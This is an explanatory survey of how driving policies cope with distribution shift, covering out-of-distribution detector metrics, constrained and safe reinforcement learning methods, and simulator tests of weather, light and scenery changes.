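# Out-of-distribution detection and safe reinforcement learning for driving under distribution shift

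## Driving policies, distribution shift and how detectors are scored

A driving policy is a learned function that turns sensor input, usually camera images, into steering, throttle and braking, or into a planned path that a simpler controller follows. Engineers train it on a limited set of recorded drives or simulator runs. On the road, the car may meet weather, light, scenery or tyre grip that the training data did not include. This difference between the conditions in training and in use is called distribution shift. An input that was unlikely or absent in training is out-of-distribution (OOD), and other inputs are in-distribution.

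Two lines of research try to keep a driving policy safe under distribution shift. Safe reinforcement learning trains the policy under a limit on harm. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection leaves the policy as it is and adds a monitor, which scores how unfamiliar the current situation is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A fallback, such as emergency braking or a human driver, then takes over.

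### From a camera frame to a steering command

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an NVIDIA system that is old but easy to follow from input to output. A single forward-facing camera delivers an image, and the first layer of a neural network normalises the pixel values. Five convolutional layers then scan the image with small filters that respond to features such as the outline of a road. Three further layers combine those responses into one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The network outputs the inverse because a car driving straight has an infinite turning radius, which no network can output, and the inverse is then zero. The car steers accordingly, and the system repeats the process 30 times a second.

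Drivers recorded about 72 hours of video along with their own steering, and training adjusted this network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its steering and theirs. Nobody programmed in a definition of a road edge. This method is called behaviour cloning, a basic form of imitation learning.

Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so a policy trained to imitate them sees few examples of returning to it. A small steering error can therefore take the car to a position the recordings barely cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. To counter this, Bojarski and colleagues added training images that show the car shifted or rotated, taken from two side cameras or warped geometrically. They paired each image with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car then steered itself about 98% of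 the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

Most newer policies output a path. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), the policy outputs a series of waypoints, each with a position and a heading. A low-level controller converts the path into control actions and carries out the first one, and the policy then plans again from the next image. Rowe and colleagues say that cloning human driving logs is still the dominant way to train such models, but that more data alone does not stop errors from compounding.

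### Learning from reward

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation as the two most prominent approaches to end-to-end driving. In RL, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more of it, so training needs no recordings of a good driver.

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple (S, A, P, R). S is the set of states. For a car, a state would include its position, speed and heading, the other road users and the grip of the road. A is the set of actions, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward, perhaps a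 point for each metre of progress and minus 100 for a collision. The policy's goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, affects safety because it sets how much a future collision counts. If γ is 0.99 and the policy makes ten decisions a second, a collision five seconds ahead counts for about 60% of its full penalty in the return, and one thirty seconds ahead counts for about 5%. Safe RL keeps the return and, in its most common form, also requires a separate cost, such as the expected number of collisions, to stay under a limit.

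A camera image is an observation, which gives only a partial view of the state. A patch of ice or a child behind a parked van is part of the state but may not appear in the image.

RL often needs billions of steps of experience, and much of the early experience consists of crashes, so training takes place almost entirely in simulators. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use the simulator CARLA. More than 80% of them rely on model-free methods, which improve the policy directly from experience without first learning the transition function. Many of these are actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses the action and another, the critic, estimates the expected return. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely.

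The two kinds of training sometimes overlap. In dataset aggregation, or DAgger, the policy drives by itself while an expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches. Rowe and colleagues first trained a teacher by RL on a simplified map-like input, then used DAgger to train a camera-based student to imitate it. A policy trained in closed loop has experienced its own mistakes, unlike a pure clone, so results for one may not hold for the other.

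### Simulators and the closed loop

CARLA runs on the Unreal game engine and renders towns and highways with adjustable weather and a day-night cycle. It simulates cameras, lidar and radar. It also models wheel friction and suspension, so experimenters can change the road's grip as well as its look.

VISTA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead starts from recordings of real drives and re-projects them to the viewpoint the car would have had if it had steered differently. The images therefore keep the texture of real roads, but they show only a little more scenery than the recording car passed. Bojarski and colleagues used the same principle to test their network, warping each recorded frame to match the simulated car's position and resetting the car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre.

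The online school Udacity made its simulator for a course on self-driving cars. It renders a few stylised tracks as seen from cameras on the car. The Donkey Car simulator does something similar for a radio-controlled model car that hobbyists build from a kit. The graphics are crude, but the physical car is cheap, so the simulator is convenient for measuring the reality gap, the difference between a simulated event and its physical counterpart.

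All of these allow closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions change the input it receives next. An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded data and either compares its output with what the human driver did or scores each plan separately. It takes few resources and is repeatable. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot measure accumulating error, interaction with other road users, or recovery.

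Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked how much this omission matters by comparing published scores from both kinds of test. For seven driving models, they compared the distance between planned and human paths with the closed-loop driving score in CARLA. A perfect predictor would give a rank correlation of −1, since smaller errors should go with better driving. They report −0.36, which is not statistically significant, and the seven pairs in their table give about −0.14. An open-loop score that penalises collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress, predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight models. However, SafeDrive ranked third on this score and fifth in closed loop, because its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. The 0.90 is encouraging but not conclusive, because it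 comes from only eight models, all from published leaderboards.

### Four kinds of shift

Fog reduces the contrast of a camera image but does not change the road's position or the correct steering. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y | x), stays the same. One of its examples is a camera system trained by day and used at night.

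The US road safety agency NHTSA has also been examining how Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD performs when the cameras' view degrades. The inquiry covers nine crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). In March 2026 the agency raised the case to an engineering analysis, the step before a possible recall. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) reports the agency's finding that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impair the cameras and had not given drivers enough time to react. Tesla replied that it had updated its camera hardware and improved the software. The agency's complaint is largely about the lack of a warning, but the crashes are not proven cases of OOD input, because outsiders cannot tell whether such conditions were rare in Tesla's training data.

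Distribution shift can come from the content of an image, even when the image is sharp. A sofa on the motorway is one example, because nothing in training matched it. Hodge and colleagues give the milder example of a Chinese traffic sign presented to a detector developed for the European market.

Ice changes the dynamics, represented by the transition function P in the Markov decision process, so the same braking in the same state leads to a different next state. The road may still look ordinary. In that case, a monitor that examines only images cannot detect the change, and detection requires comparing the car's actual motion with the motion a model predicts.

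In the remaining kind of shift, someone deliberately alters the input, for instance with a printed pattern beside the road, so that the policy makes a mistake. Unlike fog, these changes are tailored to the network's weaknesses, which the attacker searches for, and they can often be so small that the image looks normal to a person.

These kinds of shift often occur together. Snow, for example, whitens the scene and makes the road slippery. The meaning of "semantic" also varies between papers. Hodge and colleagues, writing about classifiers, use "semantic" shift for new or redefined labels, which fits the sofa. Nasvytis and colleagues, writing about RL, use "semantic anomaly" for a change in the environment's dynamics, which fits the ice, and "sensory anomaly" for a change in the observation alone.

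### Why unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. Bojarski and colleagues collected their training data in fog, snow and rain, by day and night, so a foggy road was in-distribution for their network. The same road would be out-of-distribution for a policy trained only in sunshine.

Unfamiliar input does not by itself make a policy fail. A car can steer correctly past a building whose colour was absent from its training data. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accounted for this in small control tasks unrelated to driving. They altered the physics, setting gravity in a pole-balancing task anywhere from a tenth to ten times its normal value, and ran RL policies in each altered version. They then tested their detectors on the versions in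 which the policy failed.

Driving models also fail in familiar conditions. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on ordinary junction turns in simulators reconstructed from real driving logs. Models of this type learn mainly by imitating logged driving, though some add RL fine-tuning. On single logged frames, the four models with an open-loop score planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models passed 36% of turns on average, and the best passed 68%. In nine out of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle but often left the road.

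Gao and colleagues also intervened on turns that a model had passed. When they rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry, toward the side on which that model was vulnerable, the model failed between a fifth and a third of those turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. A view rotated by 4° looks ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar images would probably not flag it. An unfamiliarity score is therefore indirect evidence of danger at best. A detector's measured performance also depends a good deal on whether testers label every altered frame as an outlier or only those on which the policy fails.

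### Scoring a detector

With outliers as the positive class, an alarm on an outlier is a true positive and an alarm on a familiar frame is a false positive. Three ratios follow:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of outliers that raise an alarm.
- The false positive rate is the share of familiar frames that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar frame, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Another common measure, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of familiar frames the detector wrongly flags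 when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers.

Comparing false positive rates at 95% recall between papers takes care, because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) uses outliers, while *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses in-distribution images. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that this choice changes what the metric measures.

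AUROC and the false positive rate don't depend on how common outliers are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. In 10,000 frames of which 1% are outliers, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the other 9,900 frames, so about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. At 30 frames a second, it would raise about three false alarms every two seconds on average, though they would cluster in practice because neighbouring frames look alike. On a test set split evenly between outliers and familiar frames, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of frames are outliers, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1%.

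The precision-recall curve shows this dependence. It plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and the area under it (AUPRC) has a chance level equal to the share of outliers in the test set. That level is 0.5 for a balanced set and 0.01 in the example above, so an AUPRC means little without the share of outliers.

A vehicle also needs one threshold, chosen before anyone knows which outliers it will meet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much the miss rate can vary at a fixed threshold, using an image classifier and a detector called ODIN. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raised an alarm. ODIN then missed 4% of the outliers from one image collection, 11% from a second and 51% from a third. Its AUROC on the third was still 0.90, a seemingly good score.

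In driving, a policy's actions help determine its later inputs, and a fault begins at a particular moment. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore also measures detection delay, the time from a fault's onset to the first alarm. It tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander controlled by an RL policy. It compares scores after the onset with scores from the same moments of undisturbed runs. One detector had earned a high AUROC only because its score drifted as an episode went on, and under the matched comparison its AUROC dropped to 0.54, close to chance.

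Detection performance varied more with the type of fault than any average shows. The best AUROC was 0.999 for random sensor noise, 0.70 for observations that were individually normal but arrived late, and 0.64 when the lander's response changed only while the main engine fired.

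## How safe reinforcement learning limits risk, and where the limit stops holding

Ordinary RL can only discourage crashes by subtracting a penalty from the reward. If the reward for progress is large enough, the policy with the highest return may still crash occasionally, without anyone having decided how often is acceptable. Safe RL makes that decision explicit by setting a separate cost limit.

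### A limit on expected cost

Adding a cost function C(s, a) and a limit d to a Markov decision process makes it a constrained Markov decision process. In the driving experiments of Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, the policy incurs a cost of 2 for every time step in which it hits a vehicle or pedestrian, and the same for leaving the road. The training problem is then to

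maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost over an episode. If a collision costs 1 and ends the trip, a limit of 0.02 permits two collisions per hundred trips on average.

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. It introduces a multiplier λ, which can't be negative, and solves

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

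*VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses this min-max form for driving. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes in the simulator, and the program records reward and cost.
2. The program averages the cost per episode and subtracts d.
3. It moves the multiplier by a fraction η of the difference, λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), so λ rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under.
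4. It updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose an engineer sets the collision limit d to 0.02, and training adjusts the penalty λ to enforce it. The penalty is currently 50, and the step size η is 100. If the policy collides in 5% of episodes, λ rises by 3, so each collision now cancels 53 units of reward and the next update makes the policy a little more cautious. If the collision rate later falls to 1%, λ drops by 1 and the policy can drive faster.

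*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe RL methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that keeps each policy update small. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, ended training within the cost limit in 12% of cases. Subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed rate raised this to 50%, and the Lagrangian version reached 96%. But the Lagrangian version's caution reduced its reward. It earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with 8 for P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit.

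The Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after the policy exceeds the cost limit, so the policy may break the limit repeatedly while it learns. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods through training on a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. A variant of the Lagrangian method that also responds to how long the excess has lasted and how fast it is changing broke the cost limit less, as its designers intended.

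λ, the weight on the collision penalty, is used only during training. The car keeps the policy from the last update, and if collisions become more frequent on the road, λ does not increase in response.

The multiplier may also have very little effect during training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) combined constrained RL with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text description. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the scores lowered the rate of catastrophes by 12.2 percentage points on hard scenarios but raised it on easy ones. On another route, which the policy never learned to complete, the multiplier term had negligible measured influence and cost largely tracked the distance travelled, so a low cost can mean only that the car did not get far.

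### Safety critics, shields and risk-averse objectives

A multiplier responds to averages over whole episodes, whereas a safety critic is a network that estimates danger at a single moment. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with intersections, defines the safety critic much like an ordinary critic, as the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Training can then penalise actions with a high predicted cost, or the system can reject them outright.

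In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic on one set of tasks and used it to constrain learning on new, modified ones. The tasks were simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a robot hand. The robots fell or dropped the object substantially less often than with standard RL or earlier safe RL. A critic can therefore remain useful under some shift. But the critic is also a network trained on past experience. If that experience included no fog, the critic may rate a dangerous action in fog as safe for the same reason the policy chose it.

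A shield checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. Early shields needed a formal model of the system's dynamics, which engineers rarely have for a car in traffic. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield around a learned predictor instead. They applied it to simulated diabetes patients, who respond to insulin differently in ways the controller cannot observe directly. The shield takes the policy's most likely actions, predicts the patient's blood glucose after each one, and penalises those that lead to dangerous levels. Glucose is too low below 70 mg/dL, but the shield already penalises an action at a predicted 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL for prediction error.

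Kwon and colleagues prove that if the predictor overestimates glucose by more than the margin with probability at most α, then any action the shield permits keeps glucose above the failure limit over the prediction horizon with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the gap to the car ahead must never fall below 2 metres, and the predictor overestimates it by more than 1 metre at most 1% of the time. A shield that requires a predicted gap of at least 3 metres then keeps the real gap from falling below 2 metres with at least 99% probability. This guarantee relies on assumptions about the predictor rather than the policy. On ice, a predictor fitted to dry asphalt will overestimate the gap far more often, so the 99% figure no longer applies.

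The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested is also less strict than their theorem requires. It makes risky actions less likely but does not forbid them, and it suspends its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 because predictions in that range caused repeated overcorrection.

Training that minimises expected cost treats fifty scrapes and one severe crash as equal if their total costs match. A risk-averse objective such as conditional value at risk averages only over the worst episodes, say the worst 5%, so rare disasters count for more. Robust RL goes further and maximises the return under the worst disturbance within a chosen range, often by training the policy against an adversary. With either objective, training only accounts for bad outcomes that the simulator can produce.

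### Encouraged, probabilistic and certain safety

Reinforcement learning methods described as "safe" differ widely in how strongly they limit risk. The weakest use training to encourage safe driving but don't guarantee it. A collision penalty works this way, and in practice so does the Lagrangian method, because it pushes the estimated average risk toward a limit without bounding the risk on any individual trip.

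A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a method that limits expected cost so that it limits the probability that a whole run violates a constraint. The bound holds throughout training if the first policy is safe. Otherwise, the violation shrinks to the permitted level. The method produced policies that worked on physical humanoid and flying robots without further training, although the paper notes a gap between theory and practice.

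Other methods estimate a bound on violations from sampled runs of a trained policy. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) notes that the gap between the upper and lower bounds can widen when deployment states differ from training states. A bound such as "violations on at most 1% of trips, with 95% confidence" applies only to trips drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

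Some guarantees rule out violations entirely, but only within a model. *SafeAdapt* (2026) lets a policy learn new tasks without becoming unsafe on an old one. For each state of the old task where some action is dangerous, it lists the safe actions, then restricts later updates to policies that still choose from that list. The guarantee covers every path the updated policy can take in the old task. One of its examples is Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must avoid holes. Nobody can make such a list of safe actions for a car that drives from camera images, and even a complete list would cover only the task it was made for.

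Some constraints still hold after a shift. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three simulated robots among three or six obstacles, then added more robots and obstacles to a map of the same size. Its method, which handles the constraints through control, stayed safe, while the rival methods became less safe as the number of robots grew and often broke down. It probably helped that adding robots makes a scene more crowded without changing how each one moves. A loss of tyre grip would be a harder test for any controller that relies on a model of the vehicle.

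### When the weather mix changes

Suppose a policy has an expected collision cost of 0.01 per trip in clear weather and 0.20 in fog, and the limit is 0.02. If 95% of training trips are clear and 5% foggy, the average cost is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195,

and the policy meets the constraint. In a month when half the trips are foggy, the average is

0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.105,

more than five times the limit. The policy drives exactly as it did before, and only the weather has changed. In fact, the constraint fails as soon as fog exceeds about 5.3% of trips.

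Fog already accounted for slightly more than half of the expected collisions in training, but averaging in the clear trips kept the overall cost within the limit. A separate limit for each kind of weather would have exposed the problem, because the cost in fog, 0.20, is ten times the permitted cost. But engineers can set separate limits only for conditions they know about beforehand and can simulate. A policy trained without any fog would have an average cost of 0.01 in training and satisfy the constraint, however badly it drove in fog.

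The costs within each condition can also change, for instance when worn tyres make every foggy trip more dangerous. Kwon and colleagues measured the effect of changed dynamics on eight safe RL algorithms for glucose control. They trained each policy on one simulated patient per group and tested it on nine others, over seven days instead of one. The targets were glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new patients, where time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth performed badly on both sets of patients.

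Training on one patient is a severe test, and a driving policy would normally train on more varied data. The result is still unusually clear because the same seven algorithms passed before the shift and failed after it. Adding the shield helped most of them, raising time in range by as much as 14 percentage points for one group of patients. The shield's predictor adjusts to a new patient using recent measurements, but Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts.

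### Constrained driving policies in unfamiliar traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also studied RL policies and tested them directly on driving. They used MetaDrive to replay recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. The Waymo scenarios are busier, averaging 85 vehicles compared with 52 in the nuPlan scenarios. The policies receive simulated lidar distances, the car's own motion and a series of waypoints, but no camera images. The researchers trained policies with each of five constrained algorithms on one dataset, then tested them on 1,000 held-out scenarios from each dataset.

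| Algorithm | Waymo test, trained on Waymo | Waymo test, trained on nuPlan | nuPlan test, trained on nuPlan | nuPlan test, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 2.12 | 3.26 | 2.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 3.49 | 1.57 | 2.85 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 2.95 | 2.49 | 9.70 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 7.61 | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 2.22 | 3.24 | 3.23 |

The figures are average costs per scenario, so a cost of 2 corresponds to one time step of collision or of driving off the road. Training on the other collection gave a higher cost in eight of the ten comparisons. TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method, had the lowest cost when trained and tested on Waymo traffic but the highest when the same policy was tested on nuPlan, so low cost before a shift seems to predict low cost after it poorly.

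Small differences in the table mean little because Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each algorithm from just four random starting points. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on their own tasks, the margin of error averages 40% of the mean with three starting points and 22% with five. The jump from 2.49 to 9.70 is harder to explain as chance.

Sensor noise had a similar effect. CPO restricts each update to a region where the constraint is predicted to hold, but its cost rose from about 2 to over 10 with even fairly low levels of random noise in the lidar readings. Keswani and Bhattacharyya then used a network related to a safety critic to forecast how many time steps remained before the next violation, and gave this forecast to the policy. CPO's cost then stayed below 3 at every noise level tested.

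The forecast was less dependable across the two traffic collections, lowering the cost in six of ten cases and raising it in four. With the forecast, the cost of PPO-Lagrangian trained on nuPlan fell from 3.49 to 1.45 on Waymo traffic. The share of the route it completed also fell, from 73% to 37%, so at least part of the reduction in cost probably came from driving less.

### Building tolerance to shift into the policy

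Some researchers train the policy to cope with shift rather than rely on a constraint to hold under it. *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, 2026) uses one uncertainty signal throughout an RL policy for the CARLA simulator. The signal combines the estimated noise in the observation of each nearby road user with the disagreement among several critics, which tends to grow in unfamiliar situations.

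The policy's attention mechanism gives near and clearly observed road users more influence over the next action. During exploration, the policy chooses less randomly when uncertainty is high. For transfer to a new town, training aligns the policy's actions, the road users it attends to and its uncertainty statistics across the two towns. The reward is higher for states that the policy observes well, and Lagrangian penalties discourage harsh acceleration and steering.

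Uddin and colleagues trained the policy in CARLA's Town10HD at night, in heavy rain and dense fog. They then tested it in Town05 without further training and in Town02 after adaptation. Because training already included bad weather, the shift in these tests is mainly a change of town.

In Town05, the policy completed every run without a collision. Its success rate in the training town was 91.2%, so Town05 may have been easier. In Town02, the full method succeeded in 85.0% of runs, compared with 80.3% and 72.1% for two other variants. The full method had 0.005 collisions per kilometre, and the better of those variants had 0.006. At rates this low, telling the two apart reliably would take tens of thousands of kilometres of simulated driving.

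Uddin and colleagues also report more successful trips, fewer infractions and less drift from the lane centre than four existing systems that learn mainly by imitation (ST-P3, ThinkTwice, TransFuser and RaSc). Their framework's reward was 45.1% higher than RaSc's, but this comparison favours their framework because its policy was trained to maximise that reward. The driving score is also hard to interpret. It equals route completion in two of the towns, at about 94, but exceeds 200 in Town02, so it can't be on the same scale.

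When the researchers removed components one at a time, the collision rate rose from 0.006 to 0.009 per kilometre without the group of critics and to 0.008 without the control on exploration. Removing the transfer step lowered the Town02 driving score from 214.3 to 194.1 but left collisions unchanged. The safety benefit therefore seems to come from how the policy trains in its first town. The critics operate only during training, so the finished car cannot use their disagreement to trigger an alarm. Giving less weight to poorly observed road users is also questionable in fog, when a barely visible pedestrian may matter most.

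Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, tested a shift in vehicle dynamics. They trained RL policies to keep a car in its lane in CARLA, with artificial snowflakes in the images, some lane markings missing and a tyre-road friction coefficient of 0.6. An adversary supplied a tenth of every control command and learned to make its share as harmful as possible. The stronger policy steered directly from the camera image and the car's motion. The weaker one removed the snowflakes from the image, estimated the lane's centreline and used a memory of recent observations.

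Validation used a lower friction of 0.5 and 50 randomly generated routes on the same maps. The typical distance from the lane centre was 0.23 metres for the stronger policy and 0.27 for the weaker. It was 0.42 for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard RL method, and 0.34 for an earlier version of DDPG with an adversary. Less than half of the improvement over DDPG seems to come from the adversary, and the rest from changes to the network and its inputs.

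This is a mild test of distribution shift. Aghdasian and colleagues describe a friction coefficient of 0.5 as representing icy or snow-packed surfaces, but real packed snow usually has a coefficient of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and ice is nearer 0.1. All the reported errors are for 0.5, so we can rank the controllers but can't tell how much the loss of grip hurt any of them. The policies also have no separate cost limit, so safety is encouraged but not enforced. On a small robot car, tested on a track with oil patches and imitation snow, the stronger policy again followed the lane more steadily, but only after the researchers had fine-tuned both policies on real drives.

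Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, asked whether a policy drives better if it knows when its perception is wrong. Their RL policy controls only the throttle and brake on a straight 150-metre road in CARLA, behind two cars that brake periodically. It sees the road from above as a simplified map, and the researchers simulated perception failures by erasing vehicles from this map. They compared three PPO agents:

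- The first trained with a correct map. It usually finished the route, but whenever the car directly ahead was missing from the map, it hit that car.
- The second trained with vehicles disappearing at random and received no warning. It became defensive, braking more and leaving larger gaps. With a correct map it finished about 70% of its runs, but when a car ahead was missing it either crashed or waited until time ran out.
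- The third trained with the same disappearances and also received a code stating which vehicles were missing. It braked less than the second agent, widened its gap when the code reported a hidden car ahead, and closed to 10–15 metres when only the car behind was hidden.

The third agent adapted sensibly, but it finished only a third of its runs under the changing conditions it had trained on. Only the first agent faced a real distribution shift, since the other two had trained with missing vehicles. The experiment compared the three agents only with each other, not with an outside baseline. The warning also identified the exact error at every moment, which no real detector can do. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to use such information in about the easiest possible setting. A detector could instead trigger a separate fallback, so the policy would not need to learn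 anything about warnings.

### How often researchers test safety under shift

Most RL agents developed in CARLA rely on reward alone, with no explicit safe-RL mechanism and so no formal guarantee, according to a survey of around 100 papers by Delavari and colleagues. Its table of reward terms lists 72 that penalise collisions. Among the exceptions, one agent leaves collision avoidance to a separate rule-based shield, and another limits deceleration, which reduces risk but makes the ride less comfortable. Delavari and colleagues add that simulations often leave out errors in carrying out commands, so safety margins look larger than they would on a road.

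Researchers who use constraints often test them under training conditions. CRAX evaluates each finished policy on its training task, over 128 episodes with a cost limit of 25. Its harder levels add obstacles or tighten the limits, but the policies in the main comparison train on those levels too. The MetaDrive results in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* come from scenarios in the training pool.

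Kwon and colleagues built their benchmark specifically to measure safety under distribution shift, but it covers diabetes. The closest equivalent for driving is Keswani and Bhattacharyya's cross-dataset comparison, which covers different traffic and noisy lidar but not cameras or changes in road grip.

Camera input would make the problem harder even without a shift. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the robots' direct measurements with images, there were five of the eight tasks on which no method, constrained or not, learned a meaningful policy. On the other three, the policies earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the cost limit.

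## How weather, light and scenery degrade driving policies in simulators

Several of the safe RL policies above drove from lidar distances or simplified maps, which look the same at noon and at midnight. Camera images change with the light, which can degrade policies that steer from them. Researchers measure this effect by changing the weather, light or scenery in a simulator and counting the failures. Most of the policies they have tested learned by imitation.

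### How to build a shift test

The experimenter trains a policy in fixed conditions, such as dry roads in daylight, and then freezes it. The policy drives a set of routes in those conditions as a baseline, then drives the same routes with one factor changed. Both sets of runs use the same starting points and the same random seeds, which fix the simulator's random choices about traffic. The experimenter counts completed routes and infractions, such as collisions and lane departures, in both sets. If only the light has changed, the difference between the counts is the effect of the light.

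Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, kept weather and traffic fixed in CARLA, so only the road layout differed between the towns where they trained their RL agent and those where they tested it. Many RL experiments control conditions less strictly. Delavari and colleagues describe studies that trained agents in mild weather presets and tested them in heavy rain or at sunset, and one that trained in late evening and tested at clear noon or in hard rain. When a preset changes light and rain together, researchers cannot tell which of them caused a failure.

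In *Don't Touch What Matters*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained RL policies to follow a highway in the CARLA simulator using camera images, and counted how often the policies drove 100 metres. The best of three methods succeeded in 52% of runs in the training weather, 18% at wet noon and 7.6% in soft rain. The weakest method's success rate fell from 24% in the training weather to below 1% in each of the four new weather conditions.

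*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same highway map but measured the average distance driven without a collision. Both papers tested a method called SVEA. At wet noon, its success rate fell from 49% to 9% in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. In the later paper, its average distance rose from 297 to 353, a change within the spread between runs. The measured drop in performance therefore depends on the trained policy and the metric as well as the weather.

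Results for new towns vary just as widely. In *InDRiVE* (2025), an RL policy succeeded in 76% of runs in its training town and 73% in another town, while the success rates of two comparison methods fell by 13 and 14 percentage points. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three RL policies trained in one town averaged 14%, 7% and 6% success across four other towns, which included highways and multi-level roads. Success rates alone don't show how severe collisions are. The policy with 6% success had the lowest average collision speed, at 5 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two.

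### Changing up to three factors at once

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe each driving environment by five factors:

- scene (rural or urban)
- season
- weather (dry, rain or snow)
- time (day or night)
- other agents (cars or animals)

The size of a shift is the number of factors that differ between training and test, from none to three. For a policy trained on dry rural roads in summer daylight, the same roads in the rain at night differ in two factors, weather and time of day.

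The policies learned by imitation. The main training set was 14 recorded drives on dry rural roads in summer daylight, where the other agents were cars. Each policy drove 100 closed-loop episodes per environment in the VISTA simulator. An episode counts as a success if it runs for the full 200 steps, which is just under seven seconds at 30 frames a second.

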